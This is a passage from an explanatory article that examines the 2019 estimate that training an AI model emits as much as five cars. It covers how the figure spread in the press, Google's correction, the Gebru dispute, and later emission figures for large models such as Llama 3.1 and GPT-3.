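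*Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reports that Google's electricity was 61% carbon-free in 2019 and 67% in 2020, by the company's hourly, local method. Google aims to reach 100% by 2030. The same search therefore counts as 3.2 tons if the certificates have to match the hour and place of electricity use, and as zero if they don't.

Strubell and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument in 2019. They noted that many places have little renewable power, but this is a weak objection to a company that can choose where to train. Their point about limited supply is harder to dismiss. Renewable energy that goes to a data center is not available for something else, as Bender repeated on the podcast.

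One of the "fallacies" Patterson and colleagues list is that the supply of renewable energy is fixed. Long-term contracts guarantee a wind farm's income, which makes the farm easier to finance, so more demand from Google leads to more supply. By September 2019, Google had more than 50 such contracts, which it credited with over $7 billion of new investment in renewable projects.

This is a good answer over the years it takes to build a wind farm, provided that nobody would have built it anyway. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge this condition, which carbon accountants call additionality. The answer is weaker on any given day, when the number of turbines is fixed. It also leaves open where the new turbines' power would go if the data center used less. If that power went to the grid, it could replace coal or gas, so the training job would still cause emissions that the net figure leaves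 out. The gross figure is therefore safer for comparisons, even though the contracts probably do some good.

Sasha Luccioni, the other guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast, wanted researchers to compare energy use as well as carbon emissions. Luccioni said that people confuse the two, and that critics of emissions estimates often reply that Google uses renewable power.

Comparing energy use instead of carbon emissions still supports Google's correction for this search. The 2019 estimate was 656,347 kWh, 88 times Google's figure of about 7,500 kWh. The 476-fold figure does not hold for energy alone. A rerun in Iowa would need about 70 kWh more than the search in Georgia because the Iowa building has a slightly higher PUE.

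## What the estimate says about AI training in general

Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions of one neural architecture search at Google. Within days of the paper's release, journalists were presenting the result as the emissions from training an AI model.

### From a table to a headline

The comparison with cars comes from a table on the paper's first page that lists the estimates beside more familiar emissions. An average car, including its fuel, accounts for 126,000 pounds (57 metric tons) over its lifetime, and the estimate of 626,155 pounds is 4.97 times that.

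The table is easy to misread. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", it lists 192 pounds for Transformer (big) and, on the next line, 626,155 pounds for the same model "w/ neural architecture search". NLP researchers, the paper's intended readers, would know that hardly anyone trains a model that way, but other readers could conclude that training one model emits as much as five cars. By the table's figures, training Transformer (big) about 650 times without the search would emit as much as one car.

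Luccioni and colleagues trace the claim's spread to a tweet in which one of the authors shared this table. Outlets including Forbes and MIT Technology Review picked it up. MIT Technology Review's article, by Karen Hao, ran on June 6, 2019 with a headline about "training a single AI model". In the opening paragraphs, which the oil-industry magazine JPT reprinted as *Training a Single Artificial-Intelligence Model Can Emit as Much Carbon*, Hao wrote that training common large models "can emit" more than 626,000 pounds. Further down, Hao explained that the figure came from a search and that BERT, the highest-emitting model without one, emitted about 1,400 pounds. The headline's claim spread more widely than this explanation. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) gave 284 tonnes as the footprint of "training a single AI", and The Conversation's *It takes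 a lot of energy for machines to learn* (December 2020) made the same claim about "an AI model".

The claim caused trouble for researchers whose models were tiny by comparison. Luccioni, a member of the group Climate Change AI, told Bender and Hanna on a podcast that people had accused the group's members of doing more harm than good. For years, most of them had used small programs, some of which run on a laptop, for jobs like detecting deforestation. On the same podcast, Hanna, who didn't have the paper at hand, recalled the figure as the emissions of "one training run".

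The claim was still around in 2025. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption", all published by April 11 of that year. Nine repeated that training a large language model emits as much carbon as five cars. The sample covers only one topic, so it doesn't show how common the claim was in writing about AI generally.

### The figure in the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

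In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, announced that Google had forced her out. The conflict was over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models that she had written with Emily Bender and others. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google was unwilling to meet them.

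Gebru, Bender and their co-authors relied on the 2019 paper to discuss environmental costs. In the published version, they compared the 284 tons with the roughly 5 tons that an average person accounts for in a year, instead of using the comparison with cars. They also wrote, incorrectly, that Strubell and colleagues had trained a Transformer (big) with neural architecture search. Strubell's team ran no search and only estimated its emissions.

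MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* made a worse mistake by describing the 2019 figures as minimums, the emissions from training a model "one time through". That is fair for the 1,438 pounds for BERT, which the article also quotes, but the search estimate is equivalent to more than 3,000 complete training runs.

In that article's account, Dean did not dispute the 284 tons. He complained that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including newer work on making language models more energy efficient. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft did mention several such efforts and argued that they were not enough.

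Google's correction came out the following April, and Kahn (2021), in *A.I.'s carbon footprint is big, but easy to reduce, Google researchers say*, pointed out that Dean had co-written it. Hanna, who had worked on Gebru's team, suggested on the podcast that Google had wanted something to cite whenever people raised AI's energy use. That may be right, but Google's motive doesn't affect the arithmetic.

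### A one-time cost

Patterson and colleagues had a second objection, which would stand even if the 284 tons were correct. Developers run one search for each combination of problem area and set of possible designs, and can then reuse the winning design without searching again each time they train a model. Patterson and colleagues compared the search to a supercomputer simulation that helps engineers design a more efficient light bulb, where it would be a mistake to add the simulation's emissions to those of every bulb.

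In 2022, Patterson and colleagues reported that some researchers had confused the search for the Evolved Transformer with training the model itself, and so believed that training took over 2 million GPU hours and cost millions of dollars. Training the medium-sized version takes 120 hours of TPU time and costs about $40. Google's team put its net emissions at 2.4 kilograms, 120,000 times less than the 284 tons. The team's 2021 paper gives a gross figure of 14.3 kilograms, which is about 20,000 times less.

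Their main example of reuse is Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google trained in 2019 using the Evolved Transformer design. Training it emitted 96.4 tons. They estimated that using the original Transformer design would have emitted another 48.5 tons, so this one reuse saved about 15 times the 3.2 tons that the search emitted.

The saving is hypothetical, since nobody trained Meena with the original design. It implies that the original design needs 50% more energy, but Google measured a difference of about a third on translation. A difference of a third would reduce Meena's saving to 32 tons, which is still ten times the search's emissions and slightly more than the total of about 25 tons when the trial searches are included. So the saving from one large model probably did offset the search's emissions. If the search had emitted the 284 tons that Strubell and colleagues estimated,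 offsetting them would have taken about six Meenas, even at the larger saving.

How often this happens is less clear. Google's team wrote in 2022 that developers often reuse such designs hundreds or even thousands of times. But the team calculated a saving for only one reuse of the Evolved Transformer, in Meena, and well-known language models such as GPT-3 and Llama 3 use designs close to the original Transformer.

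The light-bulb analogy also only partly answers the 2019 paper's argument about the resources used in development. The manufacturer shouldn't add the simulation's full energy use to every bulb's total, but has to count it somewhere.

In 2025, Luccioni and colleagues, including Strubell, called it misleading to use "five cars" as a proxy for AI training, because developers rarely run neural architecture searches and intend to reuse the results. They added that pretraining a large language model is also rare, expensive and useful to many people afterwards, and now usually emits more than the 284 tons estimated for the search.

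### Training runs since 2019

Google's 2021 paper, which lowered the estimate for the search to 3.2 tons, also put GPT-3 at 552 tons, nearly twice the 2019 estimate it corrected. Luccioni and colleagues added two larger figures from developers' own reports, 1,247.61 tons for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tons for Meta's Llama 3 family. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) collected figures for ten models released between 2020 and 2024. The table combines the three sources.

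| Model | CO2e in metric tons | Car lifetimes | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search, as estimated in 2019 | 284 | 5 | Strubell and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 | 10 | Patterson and colleagues, with OpenAI's power measurements |
| BLOOM (2022) | 25–51 | 0.4–0.9 | Its developers, from energy logs |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 539 | 9 | Meta |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4,240–18,870 | 74–330 | Outside estimates |
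| Gemma (2024) | 1,248 | 22 | Google |
| Llama 3.1, three sizes (2024) | 11,390 | 199 | Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 545 | 10 | Raza and colleagues, from disclosed computing time |

These figures vary in quality. Meta calculated its totals from GPU hours and the chips' rated power, and the GPT-4 range is little more than a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much electricity the training used. The Gemma and Llama rows cover several models each. The largest version of Llama 3.1 accounts for 8,930 of the 11,390 tons, and its emissions alone are about 31 times the 2019 estimate. BLOOM has about as many parameters as GPT-3 but emitted less than a tenth as much, largely because it was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear.

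These numbers support the 2019 paper's concern, but they don't make its estimate correct. They are also for some of the largest training runs in the world, so they are no better a guide to AI training in general than the architecture search is.

The best evidence on AI training in general comes from Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*. They estimated the training emissions of 5,227 open models, which were all those with more than 5,000 downloads on the sharing platform Hugging Face, excluding copies and conversions. Where developers had published emissions or energy use, they used those figures. Otherwise they estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it to electricity use and then to carbon emissions, filling gaps with patterns from better-documented models.

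The total was about 60,000 tons, give or take 24,000. That averages 11.5 tons per model, or a fifth of a car's lifetime emissions. The typical model must be well below the average, because a few very large models make up so much of the total (Llama 3.1's 11,390 tons would be nearly a fifth of it). Training most models therefore emits far less than the "five cars" figure, although training the largest emits far more.

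### Google's prediction and the rebound objection

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then shrink before 2030 if the whole field adopted four practices: choosing efficient model designs ("model"), using chips made for machine learning ("machine"), training in efficient cloud data centers ("mechanization") and picking locations with clean electricity ("map").

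Their main example is a translation model as good as the 2017 Transformer. The starting point is P100 GPUs in an average data center in 2017. By 2021, a newer design called Primer had made training 4.2 times more efficient, Google's TPU v4 chips contributed a factor of 13.7, and a better building 1.4. Together these cut energy use 83-fold. A cleaner location reduced emissions another nine times, for a total of 747. (They label the result gross, but by the definitions in their 2021 paper it is net.)

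The example holds quality at the level of 2017, but developers have mostly used cheaper computation to train bigger models. A second example, Google's GLaM, is closer to what developers do. It outperformed GPT-3, and training it emitted 14 times less carbon by the same accounting. But one efficient model is weak evidence of how many others companies will train.

Google's team also had data showing that machine learning used 10–15% of the company's energy in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and that two-fifths of that went to training. The team took the stable share as a sign that consumption was not "skyrocketing". But Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so with a stable share, its energy use for machine learning probably rose by around a quarter in a year.

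Strubell told Bender and Hanna that the article did not provide evidence for its title, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Strubell argued that being wrong about one search did not change the fact that there were many other large models. Strubell's main objection was the rebound effect, which Strubell thought the Google researchers seemed unaware of. That isn't quite fair, because they had conceded in a footnote to their 2021 paper that cheaper training might increase energy use, and called that a better risk than continuing with inefficient models. They did not raise the point in the 2022 article, where it mattered more.

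Meta's reported training emissions rose from 539 tons for Llama 2 in July 2023 to 11,390 tons for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a factor of 21, even though the company had moved to newer, more efficient chips and already ran efficient data centers. Meta counts its net emissions as zero for both models because it buys enough renewable energy to match its use.

The savings Google described also appear in other models. DeepSeek-V3, like GLaM, uses only a small part of its network for each word, and Raza and colleagues estimate that training it produced a sixteenth of the emissions of the largest Llama 3.1. Meta adopted this kind of design for Llama 4 in 2025. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 megawatt-hours for one version, Llama 4 Scout, which would mean about 1,500 tons of emissions at the 2019 paper's carbon factor. That is far less than the largest Llama 3.1, though Scout used nearly three times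 as much energy as GPT-3.

The prediction was about the total for the whole field, so data on individual models can't test it. Wang, Ming and colleagues' figure of 60,000 tons is a sum over years and leaves out closed models. Morand and colleagues found that the energy used to train notable models has grown exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau so far. But the prediction has not strictly failed, because its deadline is 2030 and it depends on a condition that the field has not met. Luccioni complained on the podcast that this makes such forecasts hard to argue with.

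The rebound effect is a plausible but unproven cause of the growth. Raza and colleagues, who argue for it, accept that nobody has firmly established causation. The figures they cite don't support one of their illustrations. They suggest that adapting Llama 3 for other purposes could take 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU hours of its original training, citing 146 known adaptations at no more than 500 GPU hours each. Those adaptations total at most 73,000 hours, or about 1% of the original training. Reaching even the low end of their range would take 7,700 adaptations at 500 hours each.

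Most figures for AI as a whole combine training with use, so they cannot replace the missing figures for training. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes use as the main source of operating emissions now that companies deploy models on a large scale. It cites one developer's total of 20,400 tons for training and 18 months of use, with no separate figure for training. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group estimated the energy needed to use closed models and found no meaningful relationship between that energy and the models' release dates. This is a reason not to assume that newer models are more efficient to run, but it is not evidence about training.

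Totals for data centers cover everything the sites do, including work unrelated to AI. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) examines 403 of the largest American sites from May 2024 to April 2025. The published version, released by Harvard researchers in November, estimates that the sites used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 25.7 million metric tons of CO2, according to WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), an Associated Press report. Llama 3.1's 11,390 tons would be less than 0.05% of those emissions, but nobody outside the companies knows how many training runs of that size the total includes.
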